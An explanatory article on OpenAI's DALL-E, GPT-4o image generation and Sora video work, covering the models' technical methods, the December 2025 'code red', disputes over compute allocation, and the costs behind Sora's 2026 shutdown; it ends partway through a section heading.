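# What happened to OpenAI's Sora and DALL-E teams after the company put ChatGPT first

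## OpenAI's image and video products before December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. It also reported that the teams working on the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected and under-resourced (carried in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026)). OpenAI shut down the Sora product that April. It also retired the DALL-E models, but image generation kept growing inside ChatGPT.

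How the models work explains much of why the two lines ended so differently, and OpenAI made the important choices well before the report.

ChatGPT runs on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Text, image and video models all need compute, the processing power of AI chips, for both training and inference. A training run produces the model, using many chips to process data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, such as for one picture or one ten-second clip, and it takes more compute as the number of users grows. OpenAI has a limited supply of compute, so giving more to one team leaves less for the others. Outside developers use the models through the API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests and receive results.

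### Image models, 2021 to 2025

The first DALL-E worked much like a language model. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues built it as a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies ChatGPT (*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021). It had 12 billion parameters, and they trained it on 250 million captioned images from the internet. Processing images pixel by pixel would have needed far too much memory, so they first trained a separate network to compress each image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values.

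The transformer then learned from strings of up to 256 caption tokens followed by the picture's 1,024 tokens. It learned to predict each token from the ones before it, an approach called autoregressive modeling. To make a new picture, it starts from a caption alone and produces the tiles one after another, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. Most of the published samples were the best of 512 attempts, which a second model had ranked by how well they matched the caption. Human judges found DALL-E's pictures more realistic than those of an earlier system, DF-GAN, 90% of the time. The method is slow. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, gives an example in which generating one picture token by token takes 30 seconds on one chip.

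For DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 OpenAI switched to diffusion. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, had shown that this method could produce high-quality pictures. Training starts with a real picture, $x_0$, and mixes it with random noise, $\epsilon$. How much noise depends on a step number $t$, which in their experiments ran from 1 to 1,000:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

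The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, where little of the picture remains. The network takes the noisy version $x_t$ and the step number and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the actual noise.

Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes a small part of that estimate, adds a little fresh randomness, and puts the result through the network again. After 1,000 rounds, the result is a picture that was not in the training set. Later researchers reduced the number of rounds, but each picture still takes many passes through the network.

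*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, describes a system that turns a caption into a picture in stages. It uses CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that converts captions and pictures into lists of numbers, so that a caption and a fitting picture get similar lists. A first network takes the caption and predicts the list for a matching picture. A diffusion model turns this list into a picture 64 pixels a side, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. Ramesh and colleagues tried both token-by-token prediction and diffusion for the first network, and diffusion gave better pictures with less training compute.

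They also withheld the caption from half of the decoder's training examples, so the network learned to remove noise both with and without a caption. When generating a picture, the program can amplify the difference between the estimates it makes with and without the caption, which makes the picture match the text more closely.

The main advance in DALL-E 3 (2023) was better training captions. Captions from the internet are often short and vague, so OpenAI trained a model to write detailed ones. When a user typed a short request, a GPT language model first expanded it into a long description. Inside ChatGPT, DALL-E 3 was a separate program that the chat model called as a tool. One side effect, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), was that the chat model sometimes didn't call it, and the user got no picture.

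That arrangement ended on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o's image output in May 2024 but took more than ten months to release it, and Google released the same capability in Gemini first, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. OpenAI described the new generator in the addendum as an autoregressive model "natively embedded within ChatGPT" and contrasted it with DALL-E, which it called a diffusion model. That is true of DALL-E 2 and 3, but the original DALL-E of 2021 was autoregressive, so OpenAI was broadly returning to its own earlier method, this time in a model that could also hold a conversation.

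The gains came from that shared model. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), GPT-4o could follow a prompt with 10 to 20 different objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. It could also put legible text on a street sign or a menu. Users could upload a photograph and request successive changes, and the model used the earlier images and messages as context. Generating an image often took up to a minute. GPT-4o became the default image generator in ChatGPT for free and paying users, and OpenAI kept DALL-E available elsewhere in ChatGPT for people who were fond of it.

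OpenAI did not publish the design in detail. One of the post's sample pictures shows a photorealistic whiteboard on which a woman has drawn a chain from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels. If that sketch describes the real system, the language model generates the picture token by token and a diffusion stage then fills in the pixels. This is only a plausible reading, since the picture is a demonstration image.

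### Sora, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024 with a set of clips and a technical report, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). The model could produce up to a minute of high-definition video from a written description. It was a diffusion model, like DALL-E 2 and 3, and the report describes how it makes a clip:

1. During training, one network compresses each video, in time as well as in space, into a much smaller set of numbers.
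2. The program cuts this compressed video into spacetime patches. A patch is a small block that covers a bit of the frame for a short stretch of time, and it plays the part that a token plays in a language model.
3. The Sora model, a transformer, learns to recover the clean patches from noisy ones, with the text description as a guide.
4. To make a new clip, the program lays out a grid of random patches in the length and shape the user wants. The model removes the noise over many rounds, and a decoder turns the result into frames.

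Sora could also generate still images, as videos with a single frame. OpenAI reused DALL-E 3's method of training on detailed captions written by a model, and had a language model lengthen users' prompts.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the combination of diffusion and a transformer. William (Bill) Peebles did this work as a doctoral student before joining OpenAI. The paper's central finding was that the pictures got better as the network did more calculation per pass. One way to increase the calculation is to cut the picture into smaller patches. Peebles and Xie compressed a 256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid, which gives 64 patches in blocks of four by four and 256 in blocks of two by two. With four times the patches, their largest model needed 118.6 billion operations per pass instead of 29.1 billion.

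A video has even more patches than a picture. OpenAI left the size of the Sora model and the number of patches per clip out of its report, so the figures here are only an illustration. If a short clip compresses to 50 frames of 256 patches each, it has 12,800 patches. A transformer compares every patch with every other, so the clip requires 2,500 times as many comparisons as one 256-patch picture, and the model repeats them in every round of noise removal.

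In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview on the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, Peebles explained that earlier video systems tended to get worse, or drift, as a clip went on. Sora stays more consistent because it works on the whole clip at once and passes information between all its parts. In his view, this is why a person who walks behind a wall can come out on the other side looking the same.

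The company released a faster version, Sora Turbo, on a separate website on 9 December 2024, nearly ten months after the preview. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) announced that people who already paid for ChatGPT could make clips of up to 20 seconds. Those on the cheaper Plus plan could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. Users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait. OpenAI admitted that the model often got physics wrong and said it was still working to make the technology affordable.

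OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with synchronised speech and sound effects. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the Sora team compared the first Sora to GPT-1, OpenAI's earliest GPT language model, and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the generation ChatGPT launched with. As an example of the improvement, the team said that older video models asked to show a basketball player scoring tended to distort the scene to make a missed shot go in, whereas in Sora 2 the ball would bounce off the backboard.

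The same day, OpenAI launched a social iPhone app, also named Sora, where people could put themselves and their friends into generated clips and scroll through other people's. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) called it the company's biggest attempt so far to make its AI tools social, after similar moves by Meta. The app was invitation-only and at first available only in the United States and Canada. It was free, within limits that depended on available compute, and the only plan OpenAI mentioned for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded computing capacity. The company also planned to offer Sora 2 to developers through the API.

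The Sora app reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week, but its use soon fell and it lost money, according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Staff had been divided about the app even before the launch. Some thought an app built around engagement would damage OpenAI's brand, and others worried about what people would do with realistic fake videos.

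### Why pictures joined ChatGPT and video did not

By the autumn of 2025, people made images in ChatGPT using its own model, and made videos in a separate product that used a different model.

The methods explain part of this. The first DALL-E represented a picture as about a thousand tokens, which fits easily within the sequences a language model already handles. A video takes many times more. Before Sora, researchers had built systems that predicted video tokens in order, but Peebles argued for diffusion because it treats the clip as a whole. After the Sora team chose diffusion, its model had little in common with GPT-4o beyond the transformer.

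The choice had consequences for compute. Because GPT-4o generated images itself, work on its general abilities could also improve its pictures, and better pictures made ChatGPT more useful. Sora needed separate training runs, and their results did not improve ChatGPT. Jin and Toonkel write that video models are far more expensive to create than language models because they have to represent entire moving worlds. Neither they nor OpenAI have published figures, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate. The patch arithmetic supports their claim, at least for models of similar size.

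OpenAI could have added a Sora button to ChatGPT without merging the models, as it had done with DALL-E 3, but it chose to build a separate app. The reasons it gave for pursuing video help explain that choice.

### World simulation and entertainment

From the start, OpenAI presented Sora as research with goals beyond generating video. On its 2024 preview page, OpenAI called the model a foundation for systems that can "understand and simulate the real world", an ability it expected to be an important milestone toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The idea is that a model can't convincingly predict how a scene will unfold without learning something about how objects move, collide and persist. A model that has learned this from video might later help train robots, which need the same knowledge.

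The evidence in the technical report was suggestive, but it came from looking at clips, and the report did not measure how often Sora got the physics right. People and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space when the virtual camera moved, and a painter's brushstrokes stayed on the canvas. Given a prompt that mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora would render the game and control the player at the same time. OpenAI attributed these abilities to scale alone, since nobody had programmed in any rules about space or objects. It also reported that glass did not shatter properly and that food did not always show a bite after somebody had eaten from it.

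After Sora 2, Peebles told Sequoia Capital that scientists might one day run biological experiments inside such a model instead of in a laboratory, but he thought this would take at least one more leap in quality.

The other purpose was entertainment. In the Sora 2 announcement, the team wrote that people could "have a lot of fun" with the models while OpenAI worked toward general-purpose simulation. Jin and Toonkel report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the company to reshape popular culture with the technology. They also report that during 2025 he was working with Bob Iger, then head of Disney, on a deal to let fans make videos with the studio's characters.

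The two aims mostly went together, but not always. When asked how his team selected training videos, Peebles said that some choices made the model more fun without being directly useful for real-world physics. He gave the example of anime, which people love generating. Anime characters still walk through rooms, but a model probably learns little about aerodynamics from a flying dragon.

### Where the Sora team sat

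Sora began with Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, who became close friends while completing doctorates at the University of California, Berkeley. They joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that could simulate the physical world by generating video, and named the system after the Japanese word for sky. OpenAI placed their work in its world simulation team under Aditya Ramesh, the first author of the 2021 and 2022 DALL-E papers. Jin and Toonkel report that the team worked separately from the core research group, which built ChatGPT's language models, and guarded its work so closely that former employees described it as a startup within a startup.

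Peebles became the central figure. In the spring of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to hire dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers, including Peebles. Peebles stayed after OpenAI gave him a raise, and his role soon grew to cover both training a new video model and creating the app. The credits for Sora 2 list him as head of Sora and Ramesh as head of the organisation around it, but do not include Brooks. Peebles left in 2026, about a month after the decision to close the app, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*.

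A different group handled image generation. The GPT-4o launch credits list Gabriel Goh as its lead, within a "Multimodal Organization" under Prafulla Dhariwal, another of the DALL-E 2 researchers. People who spoke of the DALL-E team in early 2026 were therefore using an old product name for a group whose main work was by then part of ChatGPT. The division between image and video work was also fairly loose. Ramesh, James Betker, Cheng Lu and Kenji Hata have research credits on both GPT-4o's image generation and Sora 2.

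In 2025, OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its AI chips among groups. Some of them, Jin and Toonkel write, were surprised at how many went to Sora, given that video earned little and did nothing to improve the language models.

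## The December 2025 "code red" and the February 2026 report

On 1 December 2025, two months after the Sora app came out, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and telling them to put ChatGPT first and delay other work. The Financial Times published its report on OpenAI's research teams about two months later, so much of what its sources described happened during the code red or in the months just before it.

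### Pressure from Google and Anthropic

Google had been gaining on OpenAI since August, when it released an image generator called Nano Banana. Soon afterwards its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November while visits to Gemini's rose by 14%.

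In mid-November Google released Gemini 3, a language model that overtook OpenAI's on LM Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers to the same question. Goldman (2025) points out in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Google put the model into its search engine and many of its other products on the first day, a much more confident launch than its earlier ones. On 20 November Google followed with Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could put readable text into pictures. Altman told his staff in a memo that month to expect "rough vibes".

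Anthropic was strongest with programmers and businesses. Its coding tool, Claude Code, could write software with little supervision, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a new version of its own tool, Codex. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic had 40% of the business market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputes these figures, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the exact shares may be unreliable.

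OpenAI may also have had trouble making better models. Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that many of its large pre-training runs in 2025 produced nothing better than the models it already had. (Pre-training is the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict text.) Altman conceded part of this in August 2026, when he told TIME that on pre-training "we fell behind where we wanted to be" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, 2026). Such trouble would have given OpenAI a reason to move compute toward language models, however good Sora was.

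People inside the company already disagreed about priorities. According to Schechner and colleagues, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers cared more about technology that might lead to artificial general intelligence, even if it did little for ordinary users. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the two goals did not conflict. Staff had noticed, though, that research progress no longer helped the product as it used to. The Information reported that a smarter model had once brought a surge in ChatGPT use, but that by 2025 most users didn't seem to care.

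Neither side of this argument had an obvious reason to support Sora. It was a consumer product, but separate from ChatGPT. It was also a research project, but the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had backed reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. The Sora team belonged to the research division even though it ran one of OpenAI's most prominent products, according to Calcalist's *Code red*, which drew on a March 2026 Journal report.

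### What Altman ordered and what he postponed

OpenAI had declared code reds before, in response to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. It used yellow, orange and red to rank problems by urgency, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and as recently as October executives had declared a "code orange" to speed up ChatGPT's growth. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, described code reds as a way to focus the company on one topic. Staff were to drop lower-priority tasks while the code lasted. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said much the same to Fortune (2025).

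The December code red was to last eight weeks, longer than usual because of the holidays. OpenAI planned to end it in late January with another product release.

Altman asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to the sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Information first reported the memo, and MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) summarised its report. Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal. In exchange, he delayed advertising, AI agents for shopping, and Pulse, a version of the assistant that would offer users information unprompted. This was a sacrifice because OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030.

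Schechner and colleagues write that Altman's top priority was "better use of user signals". OpenAI shows ChatGPT users pairs of answers, records which one they prefer, and trains its models to produce more answers like the ones they choose. Altman hoped this would put OpenAI back at the top of LM Arena, and the Sora team's work could do little to help with that.

Schechner and colleagues report that Altman told staff he wanted the company to pause side projects "like its Sora video generator" for eight weeks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025), the Journal had seen the memo, which makes the claim fairly strong. But the wording is the reporters' own. Goldman's article of 2 December and the longer one by Kahn and colleagues two weeks later both describe what Altman postponed, and neither includes Sora.

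It is also unclear what a pause would have involved. The app stayed open, and in the second week of December, during the code red, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Disney's characters to Sora. By early February, Simo was praising Sora on a podcast and hinting that its video generation would come to ChatGPT, according to the newsletter Sources. Plausibly, Altman wanted to hold back new development, which would have competed with ChatGPT for people and chips, while the app and business deals continued.

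Image generation was a priority. MacRumors includes it among the things Altman said OpenAI needed to work on. iTiger's *Code Red Alert! OpenAI Halts Ad Business* lists it second of five priorities, citing competition with Nano Banana Pro. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI releases new image model* that OpenAI then released a new image model to all ChatGPT users on 16 December, which could make images up to four times faster than the old one and edit them more precisely. The model OpenAI planned for January was also supposed to produce better images.

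The code red affected OpenAI's two visual teams in opposite ways. Altman wanted more from image generation because people used it inside ChatGPT and Google was winning users with its own. He treated video as a side project. Two months later, the Financial Times mentioned both teams in the same sentence of its report.

### What the Financial Times reported

The report, as The Irish Times carried it, makes several claims about resources. They have quite different sourcing:

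| Claim | Who told the Financial Times | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT | Ten current and former employees | No dates given |
| Researchers outside language models often had requests for compute refused, or got too little | Multiple people close to the company | "Over recent months" |
| The Sora and DALL-E teams felt neglected and under-resourced | People familiar with the matter | No dates given |
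| OpenAI wound down other projects unrelated to language models | One person | Over the past year |
| OpenAI reorganised teams around ChatGPT | Other unnamed people | No dates given |

There is little reason to doubt the general shift, because ten people described it, which is a lot for a story about a company's internal budget, and it fits with what Altman had ordered in December. The claim that projects were wound down is much weaker because it has one source and no project names.

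The second claim depends on how OpenAI hands out compute. To run a large experiment, researchers must apply to top executives for compute credits, an internal allowance of chip time, and for access to the technology they need. The executives can grant all or part of the request, or refuse it. The Financial Times noted that other large technology companies have similar systems.

A partial grant can be almost as bad as a refusal. Some researchers received amounts "insufficient to validate research". A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and vice versa, so a researcher with only enough credits for small runs may never find out whether an idea is any good, and then has no results to show when asking for more. The problem is worse for video, where the same number of credits covers fewer useful experiments.

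The Financial Times's sources said the Sora and DALL-E teams "felt neglected and under-resourced" because their projects seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. This is a claim about the teams' morale, and the sources may have been members of those teams or colleagues who had heard them complain. The Financial Times gave no figures for either team's compute or staff, and it did not report that OpenAI had turned down any particular request from them.

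Former employees disagreed about whether the company was making a mistake. One former senior employee said that OpenAI was willing in theory to support other kinds of research but made it very hard to get resources for them, which left people outside the main projects feeling like second-class citizens. Another thought the competition left OpenAI with little choice. This person said that companies were spending enormous sums to have the best model each quarter, and that this often meant concentrating on what they already knew how to do.

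The only published headcount for Sora comes from the description of PodRocket's interview with the team's leaders, *Sora Creators Bill Peebles, Rohan Sahai & Thomas Dimson*, which puts the team at fewer than 50 people when the app launched. OpenAI had about 3,200 employees that December, so the Sora team was less than 2% of the company. That is small for a group that was both training a model and running a social network. But small teams are common in AI research, where chips are often scarcer than people, and the figure alone doesn't show that anyone denied the team staff.

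### The three people who left

The Financial Times connected the shift to the departure of three senior staff. None of them worked on Sora or image generation.

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 after seven years at the company. He had led work on reasoning and now wanted to study continuous learning, in which models keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

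Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, or how ChatGPT should behave in difficult situations, left OpenAI and went to Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" job of protecting the mental health of users who were growing attached to the chatbot. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left in 2025 and suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research toward work that promoted the company.

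Of the three, only Tworek's case is about compute. Tworek had been close to the centre of OpenAI's language-model work, so his case doesn't quite fit the idea that OpenAI favoured language models over everything else. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture was more promising. If that is right, the leadership was choosing one research approach over another, as well as a product over research. Either choice could leave a team short of compute, and both worked against Sora, which was outside ChatGPT and used a different kind of model.

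### Chen's reply

Chen rejected the Financial Times' description of the company. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He also said that OpenAI had hundreds of "bottom-up" projects on questions beyond any single product, and that releasing products improved the research by giving faster feedback.

This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Sora and DALL-E. Chen was talking about long-term research as a whole, and the complaint was about how OpenAI divided resources within research. A lot of long-term research is on language models. Chen said OpenAI's roadmap led toward an automated researcher, an AI system that could do research on its own, and OpenAI was building these systems on language models.

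Both sides could be right. If, hypothetically, 60% of OpenAI's compute went to long-term research and nine-tenths of that went to language models, Chen's statement would be true, but all other long-term research, including video and robotics, would have to share 6% of the company's compute.

The Financial Times' sources complained that compute grants were too small to be useful. The hundreds of projects don't rebut that either, because the number of projects doesn't show how much compute each one received. To rebut the complaint, Chen would have needed to give the share of compute that went to work outside language models and how it had changed over the year, but he gave neither.

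His reply weakens a broader reading of the report, that OpenAI had given up on research to run a chatbot, and the report's own sources don't quite support that reading either. One of them described OpenAI as getting "really big gains" from treating language models as an engineering problem, with more compute, better algorithms and more data. That work is still research, though it leaves less room for people who want to try something different.

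### Was the image team really neglected?

The claim about the DALL-E team is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. Altman had named image generation as a priority, and OpenAI had released a new image model about seven weeks before the Financial Times published its report.

The image model came out 15 days after the memo, which is very little time to train, test and release a flagship model from scratch. Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2, a language model OpenAI had released the week before, had been in development for months, although the extra resources from the code red helped with the launch. If the image model had a similar history, the team must have had a fair amount of compute in the autumn of 2025, before Altman made images a priority.

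The claim could still be true. Nearly nine months passed between the March launch of image generation in GPT-4o and the new model in December, and in that time Google released Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro. People on the team may have wanted to move faster and blamed a lack of chips for the delay. OpenAI may also have supported image work that helped ChatGPT while refusing requests for more experimental projects. The Financial Times also did not say whom it meant by the "DALL-E team".

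Image generation in ChatGPT kept growing through 2026. If OpenAI neglected it, the company did so before December 2025 or in parts of the work that users never saw. The team may still have been unhappy.

### Conflicting evidence about Sora

The accounts conflict more directly on Sora. The Financial Times' sources said the team felt it had too little compute, while the researchers in Jin and Toonkel's March 2026 account were surprised to see on the internal dashboard how much compute the team had.

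OpenAI had invested in the team in 2025. Longport's *From Limelight to Abrupt Exit* cites the Journal's account that Peebles seriously considered an offer from Meta that spring and that OpenAI kept him with a raise and wider duties. The wider duties are better evidence of investment than the raise, which used no chips, because training a flagship video model takes a large share of compute. The team had finished Sora 2 by the end of September.

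The two accounts may describe different months. Jin and Toonkel mention the researchers' surprise just after the story of Peebles's raise and before describing how OpenAI fell behind its rivals as 2025 went on. This order suggests that the researchers were surprised around the middle of the year, when the team was preparing Sora 2. The Financial Times' sources spoke of refusals "over recent months", which points to the autumn and winter. In between, the team had completed its training run, executives had declared a code orange and then a code red, and Altman had told staff to pause side projects, so the team could easily have had plenty of chips in July and felt neglected by January.

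This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI employees were still complaining in March that the Sora app was a drag on the company's computing resources, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*.

Sources describes OpenAI as trading off compute between research, product launches and inference, with every chip that made Sora clips unavailable for Codex and the business products. It may therefore matter that the complaint was about the app, which could use a great deal of compute while the researchers who had built it struggled to get credits for their next idea. The rest of the company would have seen one expensive project called Sora, while the researchers would have seen the part they could use for research.

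The app's declining popularity complicates this explanation. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and with fewer users the app should have needed fewer chips. But downloads only count new users, and existing users may have kept making videos. It is also unclear whether the internal dashboard included the chips used to run the app. If it covered only research, the distinction between research and running the app wouldn't explain the surprise.

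The research team also still had some prospect of getting compute, since it was about to start training a new video model in March 2026. But preparing for a training run costs much less than carrying it out, and OpenAI's decision to cancel this one because of its cost shows how uncertain the team's supply of compute was.

That uncertainty may account for part of the contradiction. Current and former employees told the Journal that OpenAI often moved compute between teams at the last minute, according to Calcalist. A large training run needs many chips working together for a long time, so a team that might lose its chips halfway through can't plan properly, even if its average allocation over the year looks generous.

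The same number of chips could also have looked excessive to language-model researchers and inadequate to the Sora team, because the two groups were probably making different comparisons. The researchers judged Sora's share by what it did for revenue and ChatGPT, while the Sora team would have compared it with what they needed to train a better video model.

Peebles gave a warmer account when he left in April 2026. In a note quoted by Peters in The Verge, he thanked Altman, Chen, Ramesh and Pachocki for a research environment that had let his team pursue ideas outside the company's main roadmap. People tend to be generous in farewell notes, so this is weak evidence about the winter. His description fits better with the earlier period, when OpenAI let a small group build Sora 2 with a share of the chips that surprised the group's colleagues.

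Most likely, Sora had strong support until its launch in September 2025, after which its researchers found compute harder to get while the app kept using chips that other teams wanted. OpenAI could confirm or refute this by publishing Sora's monthly compute use, split between research and inference, but it has not.

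## Why OpenAI decided to close Sora in March 2026

On 24 March 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would wind down the Sora app, website and API, the products that used its video models. OpenAI would not offer video inside ChatGPT either, according to the Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*.

Closing the Sora app made obvious sense because it was losing users and money. The hardest part to explain is why OpenAI also dropped its original plan to keep selling video through ChatGPT. It most likely did so because it was short of compute. A new language model was almost ready, OpenAI wanted chips to run coding and business products on it, and the next video model looked too expensive to train.

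### How many people used Sora

Downloads of the app peaked early, rising from 2.5 million in October 2025 to 3.2 million in November, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. They then fell to 2.2 million in December, a month when most apps do well, and 1.2 million in January. The 45% drop that Axios reported was for January alone. From November to January, downloads fell by more than 60%.

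Jin and Toonkel cite the analytics firm Similarweb, which put Sora's worldwide users at roughly a million soon after the launch and fewer than 500,000 in later months. They don't specify whether these are daily or monthly users, which makes a big difference to the cost per user. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls them daily active users, but it relies on the Journal's reporting, so this may be DeepLearning.AI's own interpretation.

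Similarweb's figure is probably a count of daily users. Another analytics firm, Sensor Tower, counted 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, as Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports. The two figures are consistent if the average user opened Sora about three days a month. If Similarweb's figure were monthly, the two counts would differ by a factor of more than nine.

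Sora still had a fair number of occasional users when OpenAI closed it. Kling, a rival video app from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 7.8 million monthly users. Altman told employees in October 2025 that only 20% to 30% of Sora's users created videos, according to The Information. Those creators accounted for most of the cost, because making a new video takes far more computing than showing a finished one.

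### What Sora cost

Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day, one person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel. With fewer than 500,000 daily users, it lost at least $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, which also had to cover the subscriber's other use of ChatGPT.

But the $60 is the cost per daily user, and most people didn't open Sora every day. With Sensor Tower's figure of 4.7 million monthly users, a loss of $30 million a month comes to about $6.40 per user. A subscription could have covered that, but people with an invitation could use the app for free. They could make about five 10-second videos a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Subscribers got longer or sharper videos, and those on the $200 Pro plan could make clips of up to 25 seconds with a more advanced model, Sora 2 Pro.

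Sales inside the app covered little of Sora's losses. ContentGrip's *OpenAI's Sora app hits a wall after early success* gives Appfigures' estimates of $540,000 in December, the best month, and $367,000 in January. At the reported loss of a million dollars a day, January's sales would have covered less than nine hours. Most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, but it is hard to say how much of a $20 subscription to credit to Sora when the subscriber also uses the chatbot. The reported loss depends on how OpenAI divided that money and whether it counted the research team's chips or only those that served users. Nobody has published either detail.

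On 30 October 2025, a month after the launch, Sora head Bill Peebles wrote that the "economics are currently completely unsustainable", as Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reports.

### Where the $15 million figure came from

In late 2025, Forbes first published a much higher estimate of $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year. It used a cost per clip from Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. According to the assumptions quoted by Windows Central, a 10-second video takes about 40 minutes of total time on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. That could be 10 minutes on four GPUs. Renting a GPU costs just under $2 an hour, so each clip costs about $1.30.

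Forbes compared the $1.30 figure with what OpenAI charged developers for a 10-second clip, which was $1 for Sora 2 and $3 for Sora 2 Pro, so the figure was at least in the right range. Forbes then assumed how many videos an estimated 4.5 million app users made. At $1.30 each, a total of $15 million a day implies about 11.5 million clips, or two to three per user.

The same cost per clip can be applied to the later loss, to see how much activity each figure implies:

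| | Forbes estimate, late 2025 | Loss reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per day | $15 million | About $1 million |
| What it measures | Estimated cost of making clips | Money lost, after revenue |
| Users | 4.5 million | Fewer than 500,000, probably daily |
| Clips per day at $1.30 each | 11.5 million | 770,000 |
| GPUs working day and night | 320,000 | 21,000 |

Most of the gap comes from the number of users. Appfigures counted 3 million downloads by the end of October and 6.2 million by the end of November, so the Forbes figure of 4.5 million users is close to the total number of people who had installed the app by mid-November. Far fewer opened it on a given day. Changing only the number of users to 500,000 lowers the Forbes estimate to about $1.7 million a day.

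Several things could explain the rest of the difference. A loss is smaller than a cost because it subtracts revenue, and OpenAI may have made the model cheaper to run or paid less for its chips than the rental price. People may also have made fewer videos after the novelty wore off. Forbes's figure was probably too high even for the autumn, since OpenAI is unlikely to have given 320,000 GPUs to an app that still required an invitation. Futurism warned at the time that the estimate depended on "several moving targets", including chip prices and the number of videos.

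The $1 million figure is better evidence because it comes from someone with knowledge of the matter, but that person is a single anonymous source. Tangermann writes in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* that the company was burning many billions of dollars a quarter and that Sora more than likely played a big part. At $1 million a day, Sora would have cost about $90 million a quarter, a small share of that. For Sora to have played a big part, the true figure would have to be much closer to the Forbes estimate.

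### How the plan changed in March

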